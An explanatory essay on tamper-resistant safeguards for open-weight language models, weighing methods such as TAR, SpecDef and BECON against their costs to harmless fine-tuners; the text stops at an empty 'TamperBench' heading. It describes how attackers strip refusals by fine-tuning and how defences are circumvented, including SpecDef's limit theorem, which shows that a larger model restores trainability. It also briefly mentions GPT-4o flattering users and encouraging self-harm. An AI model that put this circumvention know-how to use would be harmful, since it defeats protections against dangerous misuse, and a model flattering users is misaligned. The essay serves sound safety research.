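# What tamper-resistant safeguards for open-weight AI models cost legitimate fine-tuners

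## Who fine-tunes open-weight models, and what could a safeguard cost them?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large language model has billions of them. Examples include Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss. An open-weight model is not necessarily open-source. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many developers publish the weights but withhold the training data or part of the code. Outsiders can then modify the finished model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

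Developers train most chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights of an open-weight model can easily undo this by training the model further. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a few dozen steps of hostile training, each a single update of the weights, have usually been enough. A tamper-resistant safeguard is a protection inside the weights that is meant to survive such training up to some limit. But many people use the same tools to retrain open models for harmless reasons, and the safeguard can get in their way too.

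### Fine-tuning, and why outside filters do not help

Fine-tuning takes a model that has already learned general patterns of language and trains it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. At each step, the software runs the model on an input, measures how far its output is from the desired one (the loss), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. It repeats this for anywhere from a few hundred to many thousands of steps.

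Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, which takes a lot of memory because the software has to keep extra numbers for each weight it trains. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the common way to avoid this. It freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. For a weight matrix W, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product, so that the model computes with W + BA. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W has about 16.8 million numbers. With a thickness ("rank") of 16, B and A together have about 131,000, less than 1% as many. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that LoRA and similar methods perform about as well as full fine-tuning while using far fewer resources, and *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes such methods as the practical standard.

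Companies that keep their weights private have other defences because they run the model on their own servers. They can screen inputs and outputs, close the accounts of people who misuse the model, and withdraw a model that turns out badly. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which was rolled back after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. A developer can ship a filter alongside open weights, and a careful business may want one, but the filter is a separate program that users can leave out.

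Licences are a weak substitute for technical safeguards. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that the Chinese military used Meta's models, which the licence explicitly forbade. Protection therefore depends on safeguards in the weights themselves, but Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make harmful fine-tuning onerous.

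### The people with harmless reasons

Nobody has a reliable count of fine-tuned models, but the number is certainly large. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, hosted more than 3 million public models by the end of November 2026, including over 170,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Hugging Face报告* (2026). An earlier Hugging Face report, which Constellation Research quotes, put the growth at roughly 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day over the first seven months of the year. Alibaba itself told Fortune (2026) in August that there were more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives.

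Much of that disagreement probably comes from different definitions of "derivative". In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) counted 113,000 derivatives of the Qwen family, or over 200,000 including every model tagged Qwen. The term also covers merged models and compressed copies, which involve no new training. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) count a derivative only if its stated parent is on their list of major language models and it has more than five lifetime downloads, and they exclude copies merely repackaged to run locally. By that count, Qwen was the parent of 69% of new derivatives in February 2026. So if Alibaba alone added tamper-resistant safeguards to its Qwen models, most new public fine-tunes of major open models could be affected.

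These counts are a poor measure of how many people depend on the results. Hugging Face found that 85.6% of its public models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. The counts also leave out private models, since a company that fine-tunes a model on confidential records has no reason to upload it.

Companies are the most obvious group that fine-tunes open-weight models. For example, a legal department whose lawyers have marked the unusual clauses in several thousand old contracts could fine-tune a small open model to flag indemnity terms that depart from house policy. It could run the model on its own machines so that no contract leaves the building. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists health care and customer service among the uses, and notes that a small fine-tuned model can often beat a much larger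 general one on a narrow task.

Many firms never fine-tune their models, so a safeguard that made fine-tuning ineffective would not affect them. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) examined in detail 20 AI agents that organisations had deployed. Fourteen used off-the-shelf models without fine-tuning. Of the five that used supervised fine-tuning, two did so consistently, for business-specific work where domain knowledge helped, and three only for certain enterprise clients. The sample is small, and the teams mostly relied on writing good prompts for frontier models, so the findings may apply more to agents than to open-weight users.

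Public bodies and speakers of small languages also fine-tune open models. Hugging Face's spring report describes governments fine-tuning them on local data under national law. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with too few speakers to interest commercial developers. Hobbyists and other independent developers accounted for 39% of Hugging Face downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022, and many of them adapt or compress other people's models to run on ordinary hardware.

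Scientific uses of fine-tuning can be modest. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) explains how to fine-tune a model on a limited set of words that people have rated, so that it can estimate ratings for the rest of the language. No plausible safeguard should interfere with that. A biology laboratory is a harder case. A virology group might want a model that extracts from papers which mutations changed how well a virus binds to human cells. The purpose might be to develop a vaccine, but the training data would look much like the material that a biosecurity safeguard is meant to suppress.

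Tamper-resistant safeguards put safety researchers in the most awkward position, because their work often consists of the tampering that the safeguards are meant to prevent. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports what happened to refusals when researchers fine-tuned seven chat models on harmless datasets. Alpaca, a popular instruction dataset, weakened refusal in all 21 of the LoRA runs that used it, and full fine-tuning did more damage than LoRA. Researchers find this kind of accidental damage by deliberately modifying models. Casper and colleagues credit the open release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier.

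Public derivatives of open-weight models include both harmless and harmful ones. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) tested popular small models from Hugging Face and their public fine-tunes. Some were fine-tuned for coding, function-calling (getting a model to operate other software) or cybersecurity, while others were trained on harmful data or deliberately modified to remove refusals. People also build on derivatives of derivatives. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that 7% of downloads went to models at least two rounds of modification away from the original. If hardening makes a base model worse to train, people fine-tuning its derivatives may have the same problem without knowing about the safeguard.

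In Mozilla's survey of about 1,400 developers, 18% named difficulty in fine-tuning or customising as a challenge with open models. Tamper-resistant safeguards could add to that difficulty.

### Three tiers of attacker

How much a safeguard has to cost depends partly on whom it should stop. It helps to sort attackers into three rough tiers.

Novices have no training skills, so they download a copy of a model from which someone else has already removed the safeguards, or run a ready-made script that removes them. They need little money and no data of their own. Many such copies are available, since Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

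A practitioner can rent a graphics processor, assemble a dataset, choose the fine-tuning settings, and try others if the first attempt fails. This may cost very little. Casper and colleagues warn that even a model that resists thousands of fine-tuning steps might be compromised in minutes, for tens of dollars. They leave open whether obtaining the right training data would slow a practitioner down.

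A funded team reads the paper that describes the safeguard, works out what the safeguard assumes, and designs an attack that breaks the assumption. It can pay experts to write training data, and it can combine fine-tuning with other changes, such as deleting some of the weights or merging the model with another one.

A safeguard's target tier is the most capable of these groups that its developer means to stop. The tiers are a fairly crude simplification, because skill, money and data do not rise together. A disgruntled microbiologist may have excellent data but no idea how to train a model, while a good engineer may know how to train one but lack the data. The tiers are also not independent. Once a funded team has removed a model's safeguard and uploaded the result, a novice can download it, and the safeguard no longer stops anyone who knows where to find that copy.

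### What a good defence would have to do

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) provides the most useful vocabulary for this subject. It models an attacker who trains a model on harmful data to lower the loss. The attacker has a training budget of at most T steps, which the paper assumes is too small to train a model from scratch. The paper calls a model "immunized" if it meets four conditions.

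In slightly simplified notation, M is the original model, M′ is the hardened model, and M′(t) is the hardened model after someone else has trained it for t steps. H is the harmful data, f measures how harmful the model's output is, and φ is the highest score the defender will tolerate.

Resistance is the condition that does the protecting, and it comes in two strengths. Strong resistance means that no amount of training within the budget makes the model harmful, and Rosati and colleagues intend it to hold even when the budget has no limit:

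f(M′(t), H) ≤ φ for every t in T

Weak resistance accepts that the model will fail eventually and tries to delay it. The defender looks for the hardening that gives

the largest t for which f(M′(t), H) ≤ φ still holds

and hopes that this t is more than the attacker can afford. Given what Casper and colleagues say about determined fine-tuning, weak resistance is the version to expect in practice, and it means little until someone names the attacker. A thousand steps might defeat a novice with a fixed script and merely annoy a practitioner.

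Stability concerns the model as it arrives, before anyone trains it. With g as a measure of ability and R as a reference set of harmless tasks,

g(M(0), R) ≈ g(M′(0), R)

so the hardened model should do about as well as the original. Rosati and colleagues suggest checking this on standard benchmarks, and add that hardening should not leave the model easier to trick with clever prompts.

Generalization means that a model hardened using one part of the harmful data, H₁, should also resist training on a separate part, H₂, with no examples in common. This matters because the defender never sees the attacker's data. In the easier form, both parts cover the same subject, such as two collections of toxic comments. Rosati and colleagues treat it as an open question how much generalization is realistic in the harder form, where the subjects differ.

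Trainability is the condition that matters most to legitimate fine-tuners. Take any harmless task K that the model could learn. The hardened model should reach about the same result as the original in about the same number of steps:

min g(M′(t₁), K) ≈ min g(M(t₂), K), with |t₁ − t₂| ≤ ε

Here g must be something like a loss, where lower is better, and ε is the acceptable delay. If the original model learns to label contract clauses in 500 steps and the hardened version needs 2,000, the hardened version fails for any reasonable ε, even though it eventually learns the task.

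Rosati and colleagues recommend testing trainability on tasks that models do poorly until they have trained on them. If a model already does a task well, good performance after a little fine-tuning mostly shows stability. The comparison also has to be with an ordinary model after the same fine-tuning, to separate the safeguard's effects from those of specialising. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), for example, notes that models lose flexibility when researchers tune them for very narrow tasks.

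Rosati and colleagues call trainability optional because a model that nobody can usefully fine-tune is still protected against harmful fine-tuning. By definition, that is right. But they also predict, without presenting data, that a defence without trainability would put strong social pressure on people with no bad intentions to undo it so they could do harmless training. This seems plausible for methodical and casual users alike. It also makes "optional" seem an odd word, because once a harmless user removes the safeguard and shares the result, a novice who wants to misuse the model no longer has to remove it.

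### What a legitimate fine-tuner stands to lose

Two of the possible costs arise when a safeguard fails to meet these conditions. If stability fails, the model loses some general ability, which affects everyone who uses it, including people who never fine-tune. If trainability fails, it affects fine-tuners like the legal department, whose model may seem fine when they download it but then learn their contracts slowly or badly.

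Lost knowledge is harder to classify. Rosati and colleagues let the defender decide what counts as harm, and their conditions treat harmful data and harmless tasks as separate, but the virology group's papers may belong to both. A developer could remove much of what a model had learned about viruses and still report excellent stability if the reference set contained no virology, though the virology group would notice the missing knowledge on its first day using the model.

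The remaining burden is switching models. A fine-tuner who dislikes a hardened model can choose an unprotected one, but has to test the replacement, repeat the training and perhaps accept a model that suits the job less well. Whether many people would switch is a separate question, and it applies to attackers as much as to legitimate fine-tuners.

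## Why does blocking harmful fine-tuning also hinder harmless fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning software adjusts a model's weights to lower the loss, whether the data is a vaccine researcher's papers or a weapon-maker's notes. A safeguard can make those adjustments less effective, but whether it hinders only harmful fine-tuning depends on how much the harmful and harmless data differ.

### Curvature and the speed of training

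Gradient descent, the basic method behind fine-tuning, moves the weights downhill on the loss at each step. A setting called the learning rate controls how far they move. If a model had only two weights, its loss would form a landscape with the best weights at the lowest point. In a round bowl, downhill points straight at the bottom, so training gets there quickly. In a long, narrow valley, the sides are steep and the floor is nearly flat. The learning rate then has to be small to keep each step from overshooting the floor and climbing the opposite side, which makes progress along the floor slow.

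Curvature is how sharply the slope changes in a given direction. It is high across the valley and low along it. A matrix called the Hessian gives the curvature in every direction. The condition number, κ, is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, so it is 1 for a round bowl and large for a narrow valley.

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, start from a textbook result. If the loss curves upwards in every direction and the learning rate has a suitable fixed value, then

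‖w(t) − w\*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^t × ‖w(0) − w\*‖²

Here w(0) is the starting weights, w(t) the weights after t steps, and w\* the best weights. This upper bound on the squared error falls by a quarter at each step when κ is 4, but by only a tenth of a percent when κ is 1,000. A developer who could raise κ only for harmful data would have a good safeguard.

To find out when that is possible, the paper uses a model simple enough to solve. The developer publishes a feature extractor θ, which is a matrix that turns raw inputs into features. Someone else leaves θ alone and trains one linear layer on top of it, a cheap form of fine-tuning called linear probing. With a squared-error loss, the Hessian is

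H = θᵀKθ, where K = XᵀX

and X is the fine-tuner's data. K records the directions in which the inputs vary and how much they vary in each. The developer chooses θ, and the fine-tuner brings K.

Zheng and colleagues call a model "immunized" if it meets three conditions. The first is that θ makes harmful training much harder than it would be on the raw data:

κ(θᵀK_harmful θ) ≫ κ(K_harmful)

The second is that θ does not make harmless training any harder:

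κ(θᵀK_harmless θ) ≤ κ(K_harmless)

The third condition is that the model still does its original, harmless task about as well as before. The second condition is what the 2024 immunization paper calls trainability, with no delay allowed, and the third is close to what it calls stability. In this setting, the third condition holds whenever θ is invertible, because the final layer can then make up for whatever θ does. The best achievable result stays the same, and only the time needed to reach it changes.

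The difficulty is in meeting the first two conditions together. Suppose θ stretches things by a factor sᵢ along a direction uᵢ, and the data vary by an amount γⱼ along a direction qⱼ. The curvature that θ produces there is

sᵢ² × Σⱼ γⱼ (uᵢᵀqⱼ)²

where the bracket measures how closely the two directions line up. Harmful and harmless training share every s and every u, because both use the same published θ. Only γ and q differ. The developer can therefore treat the two differently only to the extent that the data differ. Zheng and colleagues conclude that if the directions of the two datasets line up perfectly, in order of size, no feature extractor can maximise κ for one and minimise it for the other.

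### A worked example with two features

Suppose each input has only two features, and training is finished when the squared error has fallen a hundredfold. The bound then gives

t = ln(100) / −ln(1 − 1/κ)

which is about 16 steps for a κ of 4 and about 71 for a κ of 16. Below, diag(a, b) means a matrix with a and b on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its κ is just the larger number divided by the smaller.

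The kindest case is opposed data. Harmful inputs vary mostly in the second feature, so K_harmful = diag(1, 4), and harmless inputs vary mostly in the first, so K_harmless = diag(4, 1). Both start with a κ of 4 and need about 16 steps. The developer publishes θ = diag(½, 1), which halves the first feature. Since θ appears twice in θᵀKθ, this divides the first entry of each matrix by four:

- harmful: diag(¼, 4), so κ = 16 and training takes about 71 steps
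- harmless: diag(1, 1), so κ = 1 and training takes 1 step

The safeguard slows the attacker and actually helps the legitimate fine-tuner.

If both people have the same data, diag(4, 1), the developer can still slow the attacker by doubling the first feature with θ = diag(2, 1). But the Hessian then becomes diag(16, 1) for both people, and both need 71 steps instead of 16. No other θ would slow only the attacker, because the two Hessians are the same for every θ.

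Most real cases lie in between. If K_harmless = diag(2, 1), the harmless data are weighted toward the same direction as the harmful data, but less strongly. The same θ turns this matrix into diag(8, 1), which increases harmless training from about 7 steps to 35. Even if the harmless data are weighted equally in both directions, with K_harmless = diag(1, 1), training increases from 1 step to 16.

| Harmless data | K_harmful | K_harmless | θ | Harmful steps | Harmless steps |
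|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed | diag(1, 4) | diag(4, 1) | diag(½, 1) | 16 → 71 | 16 → 1 |
| No lean | diag(4, 1) | diag(1, 1) | diag(2, 1) | 16 → 71 | 1 → 16 |
| Overlapping | diag(4, 1) | diag(2, 1) | diag(2, 1) | 16 → 71 | 7 → 35 |
| Identical | diag(4, 1) | diag(4, 1) | diag(2, 1) | 16 → 71 | 16 → 71 |

As the harmless task gets closer to the blocked subject, the safeguard goes from saving the legitimate fine-tuner 15 steps to adding 15, then 28, then 55. The proportional changes do not follow this order, because a few added steps are a large increase for a task that originally needed very few. The "no lean" row is the least intuitive, because fine-tuning slows down even though the harmless data are unrelated to the harmful data. To avoid any slowdown in this example, the harmless data have to lean the opposite way by a factor of two.

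Taken literally, the claim about aligned directions is slightly too strong. Suppose K_harmful = diag(2, 1) and K_harmless = diag(16, 1), which point in exactly the same directions. Setting θ = diag(¼, 1) raises the harmful κ from 2 to 8 and lowers the harmless κ from 16 to 1. With two features and aligned data, it is possible to raise the harmful κ without raising the harmless κ only if the harmless κ is higher to begin with.

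The example suggests that a safeguard could affect the legal department and the virology group from the previous section differently. Contracts probably differ from weapons material in many directions, so a well-aimed safeguard might hinder the lawyers' fine-tuning only slightly. The virologists' papers, however, could be close to the bottom row of the table.

### Separating the two in practice

Real datasets rarely align perfectly, and Zheng and colleagues were able to raise κ for a harmful task while lowering it for a harmless one. They used house-sale records with 79 input features, treating sale price prediction as the harmful task and lot size prediction as the harmless one. Their method multiplied κ by about 19 for sale prices and cut it to about a twentieth of its original value for lot sizes.

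A cruder version was designed only to raise κ for the harmful task. It raised that κ 90-fold, much more than the full method did, but it also raised κ for the harmless task 72-fold. Both versions were then tested on 90 pairings of handwritten digits, with recognising one digit as the harmful task and recognising the other as the harmless one. The full method separated the two tasks in all 90 pairings, and the crude version in none. So the slowdown in harmless fine-tuning depends partly on how carefully the developer designs the safeguard.

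However, the full method requires the developer to know the harmless task in advance. These experiments included only one such task, and the algorithm used its data directly. The developer of a public model cannot collect the datasets of everyone who will ever fine-tune it, especially the confidential ones, and the theory gives no guarantee for a dataset the developer left out.

### From two features to billions of weights

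Applying this theory to large language models is a big step. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers linear feature extractors and linear probing. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes the features, so the curvature shifts during training. The textbook bound also requires the loss to curve upwards in every direction, and a deep network's loss does not. When they tried the method on two image-recognition networks, it still separated harmful from harmless tasks, though less cleanly. The harmful κ rose by a factor of 2.4 to 21, depending on the network and the dataset.

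The bound is also only an upper limit on the error, so the error can fall quickly even when the bound falls slowly. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) makes this point. In the two-feature example, if the attacker's starting error lies entirely along the steep direction, gradient descent with the learning rate that the bound assumes removes it in a single step, whether κ is 16 or 16 million. A high κ slows the attacker only when some of the starting error lies along the shallow direction.

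Nguyen and colleagues' method, BECON, therefore raises the harmful κ but also tries to place the released weights on a plateau of the harmful loss, where the slope is so slight that each training step achieves little. They tested it on Llama-2-7B, an older open-weight model from Meta, by fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, four-fifths of them school mathematics problems and one-fifth harmful. They then counted how often the model gave harmful answers to malicious prompts. With ordinary safety training, it did so 23.9% of the time. Raising κ, the quantity at the centre of the linear theory, reduced this only to 20.1% on its own, while the plateau alone reduced it to 10.4% and the two together to 3.7%.

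The BECON model's results after harmless fine-tuning varied by task. It scored 93.5% on film-review sentiment, against 93.9% for the ordinary model, and 16.0% on school mathematics, against 18.2%. On sorting news stories it did better than the ordinary model, with 88.5% against 84.1%. Both losses are small, and the results don't follow the simple rule about closeness, since mathematics problems look no more like harmful chat than film reviews do. Two datasets that seem unrelated may still need changes to the same weights, and nobody can tell that from the subject matter.

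BECON's protection was also modest. When the researchers trained the BECON model on harmful examples alone, 1% of its answers were harmful after 5 passes through the data, 27% after 20 and 50% after 50. Nguyen and colleagues say that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

### SpecDef slows everything

A developer can build a safeguard without trying to tell harmful data from harmless data. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, SpecDef (short for spectral deformation), which uses no training data.

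Each weight matrix in a network stretches its input by different amounts in different directions. These amounts are its singular values. SpecDef works in three steps:

1. It selects some of the model's weight matrices. In most of the language experiments there were five, chosen at random.
2. It multiplies the largest singular values of each one, usually the top 25, by a large number α, such as 10,000.
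3. It inserts a compensating layer next to each, which shrinks the same directions by the same factor.

The stretching and shrinking cancel out, so the model's outputs stay the same apart from rounding errors. Treating ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took less than 15 seconds.

A toy network that multiplies its input by two weights, 1 and 6, shows why this interferes with training. Changing the weights to 0.001 and 6,000 keeps their product at 6, so someone who only uses the network can't tell the difference. But if a training step adds 0.001 to the first weight, the product rises from 6 to 12, compared with 6.006 in the original network. Adding 0.001 to the second weight of the altered network raises the product by only a millionth. Any learning rate small enough for the first weight therefore barely changes the second.

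Rosati and colleagues prove a version of this for deep networks. If the matrices around a weight matrix are partly aligned with it, the largest curvature of the loss has a lower bound that grows with that weight matrix's largest singular value. Higher curvature lowers the maximum learning rate. When α is large enough, that maximum is so low that updates have no useful effect at the precision computers work with, and a higher rate breaks the model.

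In practice, retraining broke the protected model. The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that others had trained to suppress dangerous biological knowledge. Without SpecDef, the model scored above 60% on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of such knowledge, after about 20 to 120 steps of retraining, depending on the learning rate. With SpecDef at α = 10,000, every run failed at every learning rate they tried. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, doubled within about 13 steps on average. The paper counts a ruined model as a successful defence, as earlier work on "self-destructing" models did.

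Even with α at a billion, SpecDef changed the model's scores on four standard benchmarks by at most one percentage point before any fine-tuning. It therefore has almost perfect stability and, by design, no trainability. The legal department could test such a model thoroughly, find nothing wrong, and then see it fail in the first minutes of training on contracts.

### What is known about SpecDef and harmless training

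Rosati and colleagues list as a limitation that their method "prevents training on all distributions". An earlier version of the work presented this as the main advantage. *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, a 2025 workshop poster by Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, described a global lock that would make training too slow and unstable to succeed "on any downstream task".

The language experiments tested fine-tuning only on biological-weapons questions and harmful chat, so there are no direct measurements on useful harmless work. Two other experiments come closer because their training data were harmless. In one, very small networks learned to fit random numbers, and they needed more steps as the researchers increased a singular value from 1 towards 50. The other used a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion from which researchers had erased Van Gogh's style.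 Without SpecDef, LoRA training on Van Gogh-like pictures brought the style back within 10 passes through the data. With SpecDef, 50 passes did not bring it back, and at some of the stronger settings the fine-tuned model produced only black images.

This, and the fact that the procedure uses no dataset, make a general slowdown very likely. We don't yet know how severe it would be for, say, a translation dataset at a moderate α. Rosati and colleagues found that when α is too small to break training, the adaptive optimisers most people use, which adjust the step size for each weight, can learn faster than they would without the safeguard. This also departs from the simple theory, and it means that a safeguard with too small an α could be worse than none.

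Other safeguards do not share this mechanism. Rosati and colleagues found that the singular values in a series of earlier defences were much like those of the original model, and they note that people can still fine-tune several of these models on unrelated tasks. Their tentative explanation is that such defences flatten the loss only in directions that matter for the harmful data, which is closer to what Zheng and colleagues had in mind. But when Rosati and colleagues varied the learning rate, none of the earlier defences they tested withstood ordinary fine-tuning. The only strong method in that comparison therefore also hindered harmless fine-tuning. The mathematics does not rule out a safeguard that is both strong and selective, but any claim to have built one warrants close scrutiny.

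### The limit theorem

Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker who understands defences like SpecDef can restore fast training, though doing so makes the model larger.

The argument has two parts. The first shows that the weight matrices are the only place where a developer can raise curvature without limit. It assumes that the inputs are bounded and that the other parts of the network do not amplify signals much, which is roughly true of standard designs. The second part gives the cost of reversal. If the largest singular value in the defended model is M, the attacker can bring it down to

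M^(1/k)

by training a model about k times as large. If M is a million, a model twice the size brings it down to 1,000, and one three times the size brings it down to 100.

The defender gains little by raising α. Adding another zero to α takes the developer no extra effort, but it increases the size of the model the attacker needs by only a fixed amount. The researchers tested this on SmolLM2-360M, a very small chat model, with SpecDef on all its layers. Restoring trainability took a model about 4 times as large when α was 100,000, 6 times when it was a million and 10 times when it was 10 million. In the last case, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

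A decent gaming computer could handle those figures, but the same multiples start to matter for bigger models. Ten times an 8-billion-parameter model is 80 billion parameters. Storing them at the usual two bytes each takes about 160 gigabytes, and training takes more. That is too much for a hobbyist's own machine, but a funded team could easily manage it.

The theorem covers only defences that work by controlling how fast training converges, and the paper urges researchers to look for other kinds. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* presents one candidate, Apple's DLR-Lock, which replaces parts of the model with deeper structures that make the backward pass take disproportionately more computation. The backward pass calculates how each weight should change. Only training needs it, so people who just run the model avoid most of the extra computation. According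 to its developers, DLR-Lock withstands attackers who know exactly how it works. If that holds up, it would be a real advance in protection over SpecDef. But harmless fine-tuning also needs a backward pass, so adding computation to each step instead of increasing the number of steps does not by itself spare legitimate fine-tuners.

### Who bears the slowdown?

Rosati and colleagues distinguish two purposes for a defence like SpecDef. In what they call the safety regime, there is no adversary, and the aim is to stop people from accidentally removing a model's safeguards. In the security regime, the defence faces motivated attackers with varying skill and money. They think their method is useful in the safety regime but offers little in the security regime, where even a large increase in training cost "only deters low-skilled and low-resourced attackers".

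In the security regime, the funded team pays for a bigger model and continues, but a novice or a practitioner who knows only the standard tools is stuck until somebody uploads an unlocked copy. A legitimate fine-tuner with standard tools is stuck too, because the theorem applies regardless of what the data are for. A large company could pay as much as the funded attacker to get its model trained, but a hospital department or a broadcaster working in a small language probably could not. Many harmless users have neither the skill nor the budget to get past the safeguard.

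The 2025 poster compares training locks to digital rights management, the software locks on films and e-books, and to the laws against breaking them. The comparison is meant to show how training locks could help governance, and a law might discourage people from sharing unlocked models. The comparison also recalls a common complaint that digital rights management burdens paying customers but not pirates, who share copies without the locks. If similar laws covered models, a researcher who unlocked one for harmless work might face a legal risk as well as a technical one.

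SpecDef doesn't fit the gentler-sounding safety regime well, because the people who remove safeguards by accident are legitimate fine-tuners. Their models can lose some of their refusals after training on a harmless dataset like Alpaca. SpecDef prevents this by blocking the training they set out to do, and people who never fine-tune don't need the protection. So in its present form, the method mainly suits a developer who wants others to run and inspect a model without adapting it.

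As a remedy, Rosati and colleagues suggest limiting the slowdown to the singular values that matter for harmful data, citing Zheng and colleagues as a starting point. That might work well for the lawyers and their contracts. The virologists would gain the least, because their data and the attacker's may depend on the same directions.

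## How much general ability does a hardened model lose?

SpecDef hardly changes a model's performance until someone tries to train it. Most other safeguards retrain the model before release, which can damage abilities unrelated to the danger. In the 2024 immunization paper's terms, a model damaged this way lacks stability.

The best-documented losses come from TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. TAR is old by the standards of the field, but researchers still compare newer methods with it.

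### How TAR works

TAR simulates attacks during training. The developer starts with a chat model, here Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and adds an ordinary safeguard that does not have to resist tampering. For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues used "random mapping", which pushes the model's internal representation of each hazardous text towards a fixed random vector so that the model can no longer interpret the text, while training continues on harmless text.

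A long training loop follows. In the biosecurity version, each of its 750 rounds goes like this:

1. TAR fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker might. Some of these simulated attacks use hazardous text throughout, and others begin with harmless text and switch partway.
2. At several points along the attack, TAR tests the copy on hazardous text that the attack did not use. The tamper-resistance loss is lowest when the copy spreads its guesses evenly over every possible next word, which means the attack has taught it nothing useful.
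3. TAR tests the original model on harmless text, which gives the retain loss.
4. TAR discards the copy and adjusts the original model's weights to reduce both losses.

With θ for the model's weights, the whole objective is to minimise

λ_TR × E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

where E is the average over the simulated attacks. The retain loss has two parts:

L_retain(θ) = L_LM(θ) + ‖h(θ) − h(start)‖²

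L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next word of harmless text. The other term penalises changes in h, the model's internal activations on that text, from their values at the start of the loop.

Calculating exactly how a change in θ would alter the outcome of a 64-step attack takes a great deal of compute, so TAR approximates it. It computes the gradient at the attacked copy's weights and applies it to the original, as if the attack had added a fixed amount to each weight.

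The choice of tamper-resistance loss mattered a lot. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make the attacker's loss as high as possible, it rose sharply for the first few steps of each attack and then quickly came back down. Rewarding evenly spread predictions instead kept the attacked copy of the model from relearning the targeted knowledge for all 64 steps.

Raising λ_TR relative to λ_retain makes the training put more weight on defeating the simulated attacks and less on preserving the model's other abilities. Tamirisa and colleagues kept λ_retain at 1 and set λ_TR to 4 for biosecurity and cybersecurity and to 3 for chemistry.

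### TAR's losses by its developers' own measurements

The researchers measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and left out those related to the knowledge they were blocking. They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, before and after up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. Both tests have four options per question, so guessing scores 25%.

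| Blocked subject | Other subjects: original → TAR | Hazardous questions: original → TAR after attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 67.3% → 54.7% | 70.5% → 35.2% |
| Chemistry | 68.2% → 56.5% | 47.8% → 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2% → 60.7% | 46.4% → 28.6% |

The average loss on other subjects was 10.6 percentage points. This understates the damage somewhat, because guessing alone scores about 25% on such a test. In the biosecurity comparison, the original model scored 42.3 points above guessing and the TAR model 29.7, a loss of about 30%. By the same measure, the losses were about 27% for chemistry and 17% for cybersecurity.

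Tamirisa and colleagues also tried leaving out parts of the method and lowering λ_TR, all on the biosecurity version:

| Version | Other subjects | Hazardous questions at release | Hazardous questions after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Random mapping only | 59.7% | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| Simulated attacks only | 62.5% | 47.3% | 35.5% |
| Both, λ_TR = 1 | 62.5% | 29.3% | 39.9% |
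| Both, λ_TR = 4 | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

Random mapping alone lowered the general ability score by 7.6 points and gave little protection once somebody attacked the model. TAR still needs it because the model released without it answered 47.3% of the hazardous questions correctly. An attacker would therefore usually have done better to leave the weights unchanged.

The last two rows show the trade-off most directly. With λ_TR at 1, the model lost 4.8 points of general ability, and its hazardous score after attacks was 30.6 points below the original's. Raising λ_TR to 4 lowered general ability by another 7.8 points and the hazardous score by only 4.7 more. These are only two settings, but they suggest that the last gains in resistance take away far more general ability per point than the first.

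TAR can also protect a model's refusals instead of removing knowledge. A Llama model protected this way scored 6.3 on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark scored out of 10, while the original model scored 8.1. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that the protected model kept most of its harmless abilities because it still outscored some fairly capable open models. That seems generous, since users could choose the higher-scoring original instead.

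The gain was also modest. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the original. Before any attack, however, they succeeded more often against the TAR model (31.4%) than against the original (14.7%). This version therefore also fails the immunization paper's requirement that hardening not make a model easier to trick with clever prompts.

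### TamperBench's measurements

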